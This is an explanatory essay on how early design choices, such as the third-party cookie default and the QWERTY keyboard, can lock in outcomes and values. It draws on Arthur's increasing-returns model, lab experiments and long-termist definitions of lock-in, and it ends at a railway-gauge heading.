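# How early design choices in powerful technologies can lock in values, and whether lost alternatives can be recovered

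## What does it mean for an early choice to lock in values?

Value lock-in is a lasting narrowing of the values on which powerful people, institutions or machines act. It is most concerning early in the life of a powerful technology, when a few engineers or officials make decisions that may outlast everyone involved. The subject draws on the economics of competing technologies, the history of institutions and the philosophy of the long-term future. Researchers disagree about how often early choices fix anything important, how long the effects last, and whether a society can recover the options it passed over.

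The browser cookie is a small, well-documented example. In 1994 Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, needed a way for websites to recognise returning visitors, because the web's basic protocol treats each request as unrelated to earlier ones. His cookie is a short piece of text that a site sends to the browser, which stores it and returns it on the next visit. The Netscape team had also considered giving every user a permanent ID number but, according to Quartz's *The inventor of the digital cookie has some regrets*, rejected the idea for fear that outsiders would use it to track people. Cookies turned out to allow much the same tracking. A page can load an advertisement from a second site, which can set its own cookie (a "third-party cookie"), so an advertising company with images on thousands of pages can link one person's visits to all of them.

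David Kristol's *HTTP Cookies* (2001) describes how a small group he led at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body that writes internet standards, noticed this in February 1996. The group wrote into its draft standard that browsers must either refuse third-party cookies or keep them off unless the user turned them on. The standard came out a year later, and Netscape and Microsoft "basically ignored" it, according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025). Lou Montulli was Kristol's co-author on the standard, but Kihn (2019), in *Lou Montulli the Man Who Invented the Browser Cookie*, reports that Montulli decided on his own in 1996 that Netscape's browser would allow third-party cookies.

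In 1997, an advertising business could have chosen its ads without knowing which other sites a reader had visited. Kristol points out that advertising networks could still have delivered ads with third-party cookies blocked. Profiling would have continued, since a site could still follow visitors around its own pages and networks had other ways to track people, but blocking would have removed the easiest way to target ads. Browsers kept accepting these cookies by default, firms built their businesses around profiles, and two decades later even Google, which owns the Chrome browser, failed to change the default. In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, which Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, described as a set of tools that would replace third-party cookies and limit tracking across sites. The CMA worried that the change would distort competition in online advertising, and Fortune's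 *Google drops Privacy Sandbox plan phase out third party cookies* (2024) reports that the deadline slipped to late 2024 and then to early 2025. In April 2025 the Google vice-president in charge, Chavez (2025), announced in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* that Chrome would keep its existing approach. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority issued decision releasing commitments on Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2025) records that by October Google had also announced the retirement of various replacement tools.

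### What exactly becomes fixed

A transformative technology is one that changes how most people in a society work, communicate or govern themselves. The web is an example, but the cookie alone is not. A design choice is any decision about how such a technology, or an institution around it, will work, including the choice of a default. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, so that a different early history would have produced a different outcome. Economists use "lock-in" to mean a state that is difficult or expensive to leave.

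Irreversibility is better treated as a matter of degree than as all or nothing. In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge offered something close to a measure of it, which he called "control cost". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), explain this as the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. For the cookie default, the control cost was low in 1996, when hardly anyone depended on the setting. By 2024, changing the default meant disrupting the plans of publishers and advertisers across the web and getting a regulator's approval.

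A design can become fixed without fixing people's values. The design rewards certain behaviour, which may or may not change what people value. The cookie default rewards the compiling of profiles, since advertisers will pay more for a reader they know something about. It is much harder to establish whether it also changed how much privacy people think they are owed. Kristol cites a survey of over a billion page views in which users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies. He notes that people may not know about cookies, may know and not mind, may lack any workable means of choosing, or may trust the law to protect them. His own guess was that most users would object if they understood. He also thought that the quarrel over the standard had made the public more alert to privacy, in which case values moved against the design while the design stayed the same. The cookie is therefore a decent example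 of a locked-in design, but a doubtful one of value lock-in. Design and values could be more closely linked in machines, because their makers might directly choose which goals the machines act on.

### Three definitions of lock-in

Philosophers of the long-term future have not agreed on what lock-in means for a whole civilisation. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord uses the term when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman quote and reject this wording in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They object that "impossible" always means impossible for somebody, and it is often unclear whose abilities should count.

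Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. Suppose ten moral codes each have a one-in-ten chance of prevailing, and then a war leaves two of them with 49% each and the other eight sharing the last 2%. The war is a lock-in event, although nobody yet knows which of the two codes will win. Global value lock-in is the special case in which the feature is the set of values held by all powerful actors. The probabilities are those an observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still treating things like the weather as random.

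William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), considers this the best definition available and still prefers to drop the word. What he cares about is an effect that meets three conditions:

- it could easily have failed to occur, had history gone differently;
- it lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation;
- it changes what one should expect the future to be worth.

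On his view lock-in is simply a large amount of this, with no sharp line where it begins.

The definitions give different results for a ruling council that has complete power, faces no threat of revolt, and could repeal any of its laws tomorrow but never will. The laws are almost impossible for the subjects to change, but not for the council. Whether they are locked in under Ord's wording therefore depends on whose abilities matter, which is even harder to decide if earlier rulers selected or trained the council to dislike change. Under the uncertainty definition, the laws are locked in because an informed observer would expect them to stay. MacAskill agrees that they are locked in, and regards rulers who could change course but won't as one of the central cases that any definition should cover.

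However, the uncertainty definition fails to distinguish a thoughtful society from a rash dictatorship, as Finnveden and colleagues admit. If a society argues about its values for centuries, settles on an answer and remains willing to hear objections, uncertainty falls just as far as it would under a rash dictator, so both count as lock-in. Ord's wording does separate the two, at least on a natural reading, because the thoughtful society can still change its mind.

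MacAskill's conditions are also looser in that they don't require a particular arrangement to persist or the range of possible outcomes to narrow. For example, either the United States or China might become the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives, and that country's system of government might then change beyond recognition, leaving a wide range of outcomes possible. The event would still meet his conditions if the future is worth more, on average, after one country becomes dominant than after the other does.

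For most purposes, the uncertainty definition is the most useful, because it handles the council correctly and doesn't require a list of who can do what. But it fails to distinguish a society that could easily return to an option but almost certainly won't from one that desperately wants to return to an option that no longer exists. This difference matters a great deal for lost alternatives. The probability of returning looks the same in both cases, but Ord's question of whether anyone *could* go back distinguishes them.

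### How much an early choice matters

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) offers a way to weigh such choices. It evaluates a "feature" of the world, which can be any source of value or disvalue, from a single headache to the future existence of human civilisation. Significance is the average value the feature adds per unit of time, and persistence is how long it lasts. Their product is the feature's whole value. Because the feature might have arrived anyway, a third factor, contingency, is needed to work out how much credit or blame is due to whoever brought it about. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency*, a summary of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes contingency as a share of time.

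Suppose a feature of significance *S* lasts *P* years after a choice, and would have been present for *P₀* of those years without the choice. Contingency is then (*P* − *P₀*)/*P*. Multiplying *S*, *P* and contingency gives *S* × (*P* − *P₀*), the value added in the years when the feature depended on the choice.

Suppose the open cookie default lasts thirty years. If Netscape had blocked third-party cookies in 1996, but competition from Microsoft had forced it to allow them after three years, the contingency of Montulli's decision would be 3/30, or one tenth. If Microsoft had also blocked them and the block had lasted all thirty years, the contingency would be one. Kristol gives reasons to suspect the lower figure. Both companies were giving browsers away while selling server software to businesses that wanted targeted advertising, so he found the vendors' choice "hardly surprising". Kihn's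 picture of one man deciding the matter alone is probably exaggerated. The *timing* of the standard looks more contingent, because a standard published a year earlier would have had far fewer opponents. When Kristol's group first met in December 1995, advertising networks barely existed. The group had essentially finished the text seven months later, but publication took another seven, and by then the networks were common and saw the rule as a threat to their business.

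If strong commercial pressure keeps a feature in place, the same pressure would probably have produced the feature whatever anyone chose at the start, so the most durable outcomes may be the least contingent on early choices. For an outcome to be both durable and contingent, the early choice has to create the forces that later protect it. The standard example of how this could happen is increasing returns, where a design becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

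MacAskill and colleagues present their framework as a heuristic and allow that other methods may suit other situations better. Values pose a particular difficulty for it, because judging significance requires a standard for how good a feature is, and when the feature is itself a set of values, people on either side of the choice will score it differently.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge thought it was hard to make early choices carefully, because people don't yet know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a line that the critic Evgeny Morozov quotes in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Once the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. By then, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, groups with an interest in keeping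 the technology have grown up around it.

The cookie partly fits Collingridge's dilemma, in which people don't know a technology's harms early on and can't easily change it once they do. When journalists asked Kristol in 1997 whether he knew of any actual violation of privacy by third-party cookies, he said no. Evidence came in January 2000, when it emerged that the advertising company DoubleClick, by then merged with a database marketer, had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge. By then the default had been hard to change for three years. But Kristol's group had seen the danger in 1996, before most of the industry existed. The group lacked proof, and it also had little power to act from the start, because it had no control over the two companies that wrote the browsers.

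Genus and Stirling report another objection to the dilemma, that it separates "technology" from "society" too cleanly and exaggerates the contrast between early and late, when in practice engineers, users and regulators keep renegotiating a technology throughout its development. Collingridge himself did not think the early ignorance was total. People can learn from similar past decisions even when they know little about the new device, and they can prefer options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they choose wrongly.

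### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about early choices can now be set out.

1. Some early choices about powerful technologies are contingent.
2. The effects of those choices persist.
3. Later generations cannot recover the alternatives that the choices shut out.
4. Some of those alternatives were worth having.

If all four are true of the same early choice, that choice can deprive later generations of something valuable that they cannot get back. Choices that were contingent but quickly undone do not support the argument, and neither do permanent choices that were always going to happen.

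Sceptics who think the future is already more or less settled deny the first premise. Finnveden and colleagues describe two versions of this view. Competition might drive intelligent life towards whatever reproduces fastest, or moral reflection might lead it to the same values from almost any starting point. In either case, the early choice would make no lasting difference. Finnveden and colleagues think a reasonable person could find either outcome probable. The commercial explanation of the cookie default is a similar objection on a smaller scale.

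One objection to the second premise, which MacAskill calls the "wash out" objection, is that civilisation has always been in flux and the effects of any action fade over long enough periods. He replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles, and that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) might remove some causes of past flux, such as the deaths of rulers. This reply is about future technology, so it does not show that choices made about older technologies have lasted.

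Against the third premise, sceptics say that people can correct their mistakes later. The strength of this objection depends on what happened to the alternative. A *displaced* alternative lost but is still known well enough to be taken up again. One example is blocking third-party cookies by default, which Chrome's private browsing mode already does. A *destroyed* alternative once existed, but its carriers or records are wholly or partly gone. MacAskill mentions Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France against which Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209. The crusaders killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe, though some records survive. An *unexplored* alternative was never developed. In 1997 Kristol's colleagues discussed "certified cookies", each carrying a statement, signed by an auditor, of how the site would use it. The browser would check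 this statement against the user's preferences. Browser makers never took up the scheme, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

One objection to the fourth premise is that the losing options lost because they were worse. People can test this for displaced alternatives by comparing them with the winning option. They can't make that comparison for an alternative that was never explored, so confident claims that it would have been better or useless are equally hard to support. The winning option may also have shaped what people who grew up with it want, in which case their satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing of value was lost.

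## How can a small early lead shut out other designs?

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a simple model of how an early choice can create the forces that later protect it. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it.

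Arthur starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody prefers left or right, but each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it. A trivial event, such as a dog running into the road, puts one side slightly ahead. Other drivers then join the majority, and soon everyone drives on the same side. Someone who knew all the drivers' preferences still could not have predicted which side they would choose.

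### Arthur's model, step by step

Two designs, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People come to the market one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each chooses A or B permanently. Half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B. An observer knows everything about this market except the order in which people will arrive, so to the observer the next arrival is equally likely to be an R or an S. Arthur's "small events" are whatever determines that order. They only have to be too fine-grained for the observer to know about, not truly random.

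Each design also becomes more valuable as people adopt it. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

While the two designs have similar numbers of users, everyone follows their own taste. A's lead over B rises by one whenever an R arrives and falls by one whenever an S arrives, so it follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Taste is worth 2 points, as much as 20 extra users. Once A leads by 21, an arriving S gets slightly more from A than from B, and chooses A. From then on both types choose A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets 21 ahead. Mathematicians call these two leads absorbing barriers, because the random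 walk ends when it reaches either of them.

Because the coin is fair, A's lead does not change on average, so the average final lead must equal the starting lead. The final lead is +21 if A wins and −21 if B wins, so if *p* is the probability that A wins, the average final lead is 42*p* − 21. If A and B start tied, this average is zero, so *p* is one half. If A starts with five users and B with none, the average is 5, so *p* is 26/42, or about 62%.

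Starting from a tie, the contest takes 441 adopters on average, because it ends when one design leads by 21 and the square of the lead grows by an average of one with each adopter. (A lead of *d* becomes either *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the average of the two squares is *d*² + 1.) A head start of five shortens the average only to 416. If the contest did end with the 441st adopter, the winner would have 231 users and the loser 210. The winner would then hold just 52% of the market, so few people looking at the market shares would guess that the contest was over.

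Quality still affects which design wins. If everyone gets one extra point from A, S types switch to A once it leads by 11, while R types switch to B only once it leads by 31. A's chance of winning from a tie rises to 31/42, or 74%. A lead of ten users would have had the same effect, so one point of quality is worth ten users in this market. A design that is a point worse for everybody still has a 62% chance of winning if it starts 15 users ahead. Chance can decide between designs of similar quality, but with no head start, a design that is more than two points worse never wins, because even the people with a taste for it choose the other one.

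A small early lead doesn't shut out other designs if returns to adoption stay constant or diminish. With constant returns, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead wanders but becomes trivial relative to the size of the market. After 10,000 adopters, a typical lead is about 100, which puts the leader at 50.5%. With diminishing returns, a design becomes less attractive as more people use it, as happens with hydroelectric power when the good dam sites run out. Both types of adopter then choose whichever design is behind, and market shares return to half and half. In both cases early events average out, so tastes and costs are enough to explain the outcome. Explaining it under increasing returns also requires knowing the order in which adopters arrived.

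Increasing returns do not always produce a single winner. Arthur points out that both designs can survive if the benefits of adoption level off before either gets far enough ahead. A small market may also run out of customers before either design locks in. With only 200 adopters, the example above would lock in roughly a quarter of the time. Crowding can also let rivals coexist, for instance when sellers want many buyers but few rival sellers. Ellison and Fudenberg's *Knife-Edge or Plateau* finds that two markets of quite different sizes can then survive together, and that one collapses only if it falls below a critical size. Apple's iOS and Google's Android have shared the American smartphone market for years in this way, while the much smaller Windows Mobile disappeared.

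Lock-in can also occur without any contingency. Suppose that everyone is of type R, and that B improves by 0.2 per adopter while A still improves by 0.1. The first person chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 8, and every later person does the same. After a hundred adopters, the next person gets 20 from A, but would have got 28 from B if all the earlier adopters had chosen it. Everyone chose sensibly at the time, yet the outcome is worse than it could have been, and it was completely predictable. Of the four premises in the argument about early choices, this case satisfies the second and the fourth but not the first.

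### Why nobody leaves

Suppose A has won the original contest and now has 1,000 users to B's 400. A newcomer of type R gets 110 points from A and 48 from B, so B would have to become more than 62 points better to attract that person. A small subsidy for B would not change the newcomer's choice, and the subsidy needed grows by 0.1 points with every further adopter of A.

B would need a much smaller improvement if people could move together. Arthur's model fixes each person's payoff at the moment of choice, so this comparison instead treats the 0.1 as a benefit that every user gets from every other current user, as with telephones. A type-R newcomer would then get 150 if all 1,400 users were on A and 148 if they were all on B. If B improved by just over 2 points, R types would prefer that everyone used it, as S types already do. The other 60 points of the gap come from what other people are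 using. Nothing physical prevents the move, and everyone might even want it, but each person loses heavily by going first.

A government or a large buyer could in principle organise a switch to another design. Arthur warns that such a policy is hard to get right, because a modest subsidy to the losing design changes nothing, while a large one may drive out the winner and leave the market just as locked in as before.

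### Where increasing returns come from

In the calculation above, increasing returns come from a network benefit. They can also come from other sources, and the source affects how easily people can switch to another design.

Networks are the simplest case. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a gauge that its connecting lines also use. If a network is all that keeps people on a design, they lose by switching only because others haven't switched, and the alternative becomes just as useful once everyone adopts it.

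Learning creates a different obstacle to switching. Engineers improve a design by watching it in use, as they did with supersonic aircraft once the first ones had flown. If A's advantage comes from 1,000 users' worth of experience, moving everybody to B does not transfer that experience. People would have to accept a worse design while it was being developed, without knowing in advance how good it would become. B is therefore held back partly because it really is worse, as a result of A's early lead. Arthur concludes that historians can't infer from the superiority of today's petrol cars that the petrol engine was inherently better than steam, because steam cars did not get the same decades of development.

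Complementary investment also favors the established design. People buy machines that fit it, train for it and write manuals about it. Switching to another design means paying for much of this again, and users can't avoid that switching cost by agreeing to switch together.

A design can gain a lead before it has any users if people expect it to win. If most people think that design A will prevail, then A is the sensible choice for anyone who cares about the future size of the network, and the prediction comes true even if it had little basis. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, finds that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse. But expectations can also change quickly, and a credible announcement that everyone is about to switch may be enough to make them switch.

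In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that these mechanisms are stronger in politics than in markets. Political action is usually collective, so joining a new party is pointless unless many others join. Laws and institutions apply to everyone, including those who dislike them, and people build careers and organisations around them. A firm with a bad product sees its sales fall, but in politics it's often hard to tell whether a policy has failed, or which policy caused a bad outcome.

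Pierson also argued that political winners can use their authority to change the rules in their own favour, whereas no one in Arthur's model can manipulate the payoffs. In the worked example, A has a 74% chance of winning with a lead of ten users. If A's supporters can use that lead to impose a one-point tax on anyone who chooses B, the chance rises to 41/42, or about 98%. Pierson thought mistakes were harder to correct in politics too, because there is less competition to remove bad institutions, politicians have short time horizons, and the founders of institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. His argument is mostly about mechanisms, though, and doesn't establish how often a small political lead has decided an outcome.

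### Eight histories of the same music market

History normally runs only once, so nobody can observe what would have happened if early events had gone differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running several histories side by side in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site popular with American teenagers. Participants chose which songs to listen to, rated each one they heard and could then download it for free.

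In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others went into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order, while in the second, people in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top.

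Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in an independent group, whose members chose without seeing the download counts. In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group, with bigger hits and bigger flops. The hits also differed from world to world. To test whether this was just ordinary variation, the researchers randomly split the independent group in half a thousand times, and found that pairs of worlds differed more than pairs of halves did. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were larger in the second experiment, where the ranking made popularity more conspicuous. But the participants also differed (36% were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second), so comparisons between the experiments are less secure than comparisons within each.

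The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Arthur's model has roughly the same pattern, in that luck can decide between close competitors but can't make a design win if everyone finds it much worse.

The mechanism is different, however, because a song does not get better when other people download it. The median participant listened to only one of the 48 songs. Popularity probably worked mainly by directing people's attention, so many losing songs lost because few people played them. Each world reached a clear consensus about which songs were good, and comparing the eight worlds shows how much of it was accidental. Someone who saw only one world might reasonably have assumed that the consensus reflected listeners' tastes.

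The experiments are good evidence that outcomes can depend on which songs happen to become popular early, but only weak evidence that those outcomes last. They ran for 69 and 83 days, each person took part only once, and nobody tried to revive a losing song.

### Markets that escaped the worse option

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to produce lock-in to an inferior design in a laboratory, and failed. Their game resembles one in which two buyers and two sellers each choose which of two islands to trade on. Each person wants to meet many of the opposite type and few competitors, and the islands charge different entry fees. In one version, if all four meet on the same island, each earns 7 points after fees on the worse island or 9 on the better one. Someone who leaves the worse island alone earns only 1. In theory, the group could get stuck there because nobody gains by moving first.

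Each market lasted 15 rounds. Only one island, usually the worse one, was open for the first five rounds, and then the other opened. Eighty people took part in groups of four, according to Hossain's university (HKUST, 2010). Players never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty markets, according to the researchers' summary in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (Marginal Revolution, 2009). When the better island was also the more expensive one, it took four rounds to attract 90% of the players. When the worse island opened second, its novelty drew some people away, but only for two rounds. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) again found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when quality was the main difference, even where the theory allowed both to survive.

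Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in to an inferior product lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, tested how robust that result was. They first repeated the original game with 48 students at a Norwegian business school, and the students again moved to the better island. With another 60 students, they raised only the payoff for being the sole seller facing both buyers on the worse island (or the sole buyer facing both sellers). In the version described above, it rose from 8 to 19 points after fees. In theory this should make no difference, because the other seller would do better to follow, so the situation can't last. But where the worse island had opened first, the better one now attracted less than 30% of choices over the last ten rounds.

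Even so, the students did not lock in to the worse island. In the final set of rounds, 27% changed islands from one round to the next, compared with 4% in the original game. Heggedal and Helland attribute these failures to simple learning from reward, in which people return to whatever has recently paid well, rather than to an inferior standard becoming established. They also found that opening the worse island first made students less likely to choose the better one, by about 9 percentage points in the original game and 11 in the altered one, though the 9-point estimate is less certain. A head start therefore had some effect, but much less than in Arthur's model.

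### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably that players on the islands could choose again freely every round, while Arthur's adopters choose once and stay. If the 1,000 users of A could switch freely every morning, A's lead would be much less secure.

Hossain and Morgan's groups were also small enough to make coordination easy, even though the players could not talk to each other. On the worse island, one buyer and one seller who leave together earn 7 points each, the same as before, so two of the four people can start a move without losing points. In the market with 1,400 users, a pair who left A for B would lose about 60 points each.

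The island players could also see the payoffs of both options in a table. A player who assumes that the other three will choose by coin toss can expect about 5.4 points on the better island and 3.9 on the other, so even a naive first guess tends to be right. In the altered game, this margin shrinks to about a tenth of a point. *When Do Markets Tip?* (Hossain and Morgan, 2013) shows more generally that if people reason only a few steps ahead, the theory predicts one outcome where perfect rationality would allow several. The music listeners had no such table and could find out whether a song was good only by spending time on it, which most of them didn't do.

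Finally, the early rounds of the experiment did not improve either island for later rounds. Bozzo (2009) objected soon after the experiment appeared that its payoffs leave out learning by doing and the growth of complementary products, and that one could easily choose payoffs like Arthur's that would lock a market in quickly. This seems right, since five rounds of monopoly gave the worse island no better engineering and no trained workforce. Hossain and Morgan did show that expectations and habit alone do little to protect an inferior incumbent when a few well-informed people can move freely. They did not test an incumbent that has improved with use and is expensive to leave, the conditions that make Arthur's lock-in strong.

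In some respects, a new moral code or constitution is more like the music market than the islands. People can't look up its quality in a table, and few try many alternatives. It may also be hard to leave. But the researchers could judge which songs were good from the choices of a group of independent listeners, and no such group exists for a moral code or constitution.

### Three degrees of path dependence

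Even where an early lead decided the outcome, it may have done no harm. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995).

In the first degree, the outcome depends on early events but is no worse than the alternative. Examples include which side of the road people drive on and the original contest between A and B. With equal numbers of R and S types, total payoffs are the same whichever design wins. The S types would prefer B, but in a network of 1,400 even they get 148 points when everyone uses A, compared with 80 if each type used the design it prefers.

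In the second degree, people later regret the outcome, but the original decision was not an error because nobody could have known better at the time. The market in which B improves twice as fast as A is an example if the early adopters could not have learned about B's potential.

Only the third degree implies an avoidable mistake. *QWERTY in the Long Run* (Langlois, 2009) summarises it as an outcome that is regrettable afterwards and that somebody could have remedied beforehand. Suppose someone in the same market knows how fast B will improve. The first adopter needs a subsidy of about 2 points to choose B and the second needs 1.8, falling to 0.2 for the tenth. About 11 points in total would put the whole market on the better path. If the same person waits until A has a hundred adopters, the first convert needs 12 points, and it takes about 366 points in total before people choose B unaided.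 The total subsidy rises more than thirtyfold, while the evidence about B does not improve because nobody is using it.

Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, because a known and avoidable loss is also an opportunity for profit. Whoever owned B could spend the 11 points and recover them later by charging its users. Arthur's model rules this out by assuming that nobody owns either design or can set its price. How serious lock-in is in ordinary markets therefore depends a good deal on whether the losing designs had owners with money and patience. The cookie default doesn't settle the matter, because the browser companies that could have changed it had little reason to regret it.

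The profit argument is weaker for values and institutions because nobody can patent a moral code and charge later generations for living by it, although churches and parties do spend heavily on promoting theirs. The distinction between the second and third degrees also matters less to later generations, since it only shows whether anyone was at fault. If they want the better option back, their prospects depend either way on how much of it is left and how hard it would be to return to it.

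## Did inferior technologies really win and stay?

In Arthur's model, a worse design can win and keep its lead, but a model can't show how often this happens. Economists have mostly argued about this using individual cases, especially the typewriter keyboard, railway gauge, the nuclear reactor and the petrol car. For each case, it helps to ask whether the winner could easily have lost, whether it was worse than its rivals, how long it lasted, and what became of the losers. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence on one of these questions as if it settled the others.

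### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each letter sat on a metal arm, or typebar, that swung up to hit the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see the print. Typebars struck in quick succession tended to jam, and the machine then printed the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes started with an alphabetical keyboard and rearranged it by trial and error over six years. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics made the last few changes to the layout.

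QWERTY's early lead was small. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival inventors were already avoiding jams by putting the type on a wheel or cylinder. Two successful rivals, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had the letters to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of wheel and cylinder machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

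David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers first adapted to Remington's keyboard. Few employers would train typists, who could take the skill elsewhere, so learners chose the keyboard that most offices had, and offices bought the one that most typists knew. Other manufacturers adopted that keyboard because they could change their keys cheaply, while trained typists would have had to unlearn a habit.

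David also claimed that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He pointed to the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s, citing US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work, and an Apple advertisement promising 20–40% more speed.

This evidence has turned out to be poor. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak himself conducted a 1944 Navy study that strongly favoured the new layout, and that he stood to earn licence fees from the layout. A 1956 test of 20 typists for the federal government found no justification for switching. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990), the best-known rebuttal of David, disputes the claim that Dvorak's layout is superior. The ergonomic studies it cites put Dvorak's speed advantage at 2.3%, 5%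 and 6.2%, according to *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011). *Path Dependence* quotes a higher estimate, about 10%, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.

Whether it is worth switching to Dvorak depends a lot on how much faster it is. Suppose a typist spends four hours a day at the keyboard and needs 100 hours to retrain. If Dvorak makes her 30% faster, she saves 55 minutes a day and recovers the time in about 108 working days. If it makes her 5% faster, she saves 11 minutes a day, and recovering the time takes more than two years. A beginner has nothing to unlearn, but she still needs to find a Dvorak keyboard wherever she works.

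Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the rebuttal, grants that the past influences the future because some things are durable. The controversial claim is that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them, so markets can't be trusted. The small numbers are strong evidence against that claim, but weaker evidence that QWERTY was never locked in. Kay points out that even a 2.3% advantage would normally help a product beat its competitors unless something prevented it.

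Liebowitz and Margolis also did little to challenge David's account of how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on their own keyboards, but *Path Dependence* notes that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered.

### Would QWERTY win again?

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, approached the question by studying the typewriter's mechanism. On the early Remingtons, the typebars hung in a circle, and adjacent ones were the most likely to jam. With 26 letters and only 44 typebars (later 42), some letters had to be neighbours. Kay found that QWERTY's neighbours in the circle are letters that rarely occur together in English, such as H and N.

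Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* measures the benefit by searching *A Tale of Two Cities* for pairs of letters that would have been neighbours on an 1896 Remington.

| Layout | Risky pairs in the novel | Roughly one in every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

Kay concluded that if history could be rerun, QWERTY would beat Dvorak every time. His counts make it very hard to believe that the layout was arbitrary. But Dvorak's keyboard did not exist in the 1890s, when QWERTY's rivals included the Ideal keyboard, used on machines such as the Hammond that had no typebars to jam. Kay's counts can't show whether QWERTY would still have won if the first touch-typing teachers had used a Hammond.

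Kay's later history of the typewriter gives David some support. In 1897 Underwood introduced a machine whose typebars struck the front of the paper, so that typists could see their work. Kay agrees that the machine kept QWERTY because the layout was already locked in through the forces that David and Arthur described. But QWERTY had been designed for a different machine, and the new arrangement of typebars destroyed its protection against jams. Dvorak would have jammed less on these machines. The problem lasted some sixty years, until IBM's Selectric replaced typebars with a rotating ball in the early 1960s.

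The spread of QWERTY to Spanish also counts against the view that good design explains everything. French, German and Italian typewriters got their own variants, which moved a few letters to suit the language. Where the layouts differ, Kay found 1,330 risky pairs for QWERTY in one Spanish novel and none for the French layout, AZERTY. Spanish speakers got QWERTY anyway. Kay tentatively suggests that this was because manufacturers thought a Spanish variant wasn't worth the effort and American exporters dominated the market.

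In 2011 Kay considered his evidence "strongly supportive" of David and Arthur. By 2025, Galbraith and Kay argued that QWERTY is not a case of path dependence at all. One of their reasons is that modern software lets anyone rearrange a keyboard, yet QWERTY remains dominant. This suggests that most people see little to gain from the alternatives, especially since new typists have no old habit to overcome. But rearranging the keys was always the easy part of switching. In 1985 David mentioned that the Apple IIc had a switch for converting its keyboard to Dvorak, and he doubted that people would use it much.

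QWERTY is good evidence that a design can remain in use after the problem it solved has gone, but it does little to show that choosing it was a serious mistake. The best-known alternative is at most modestly better and is still available to anyone who wants it.

### Railway gauge

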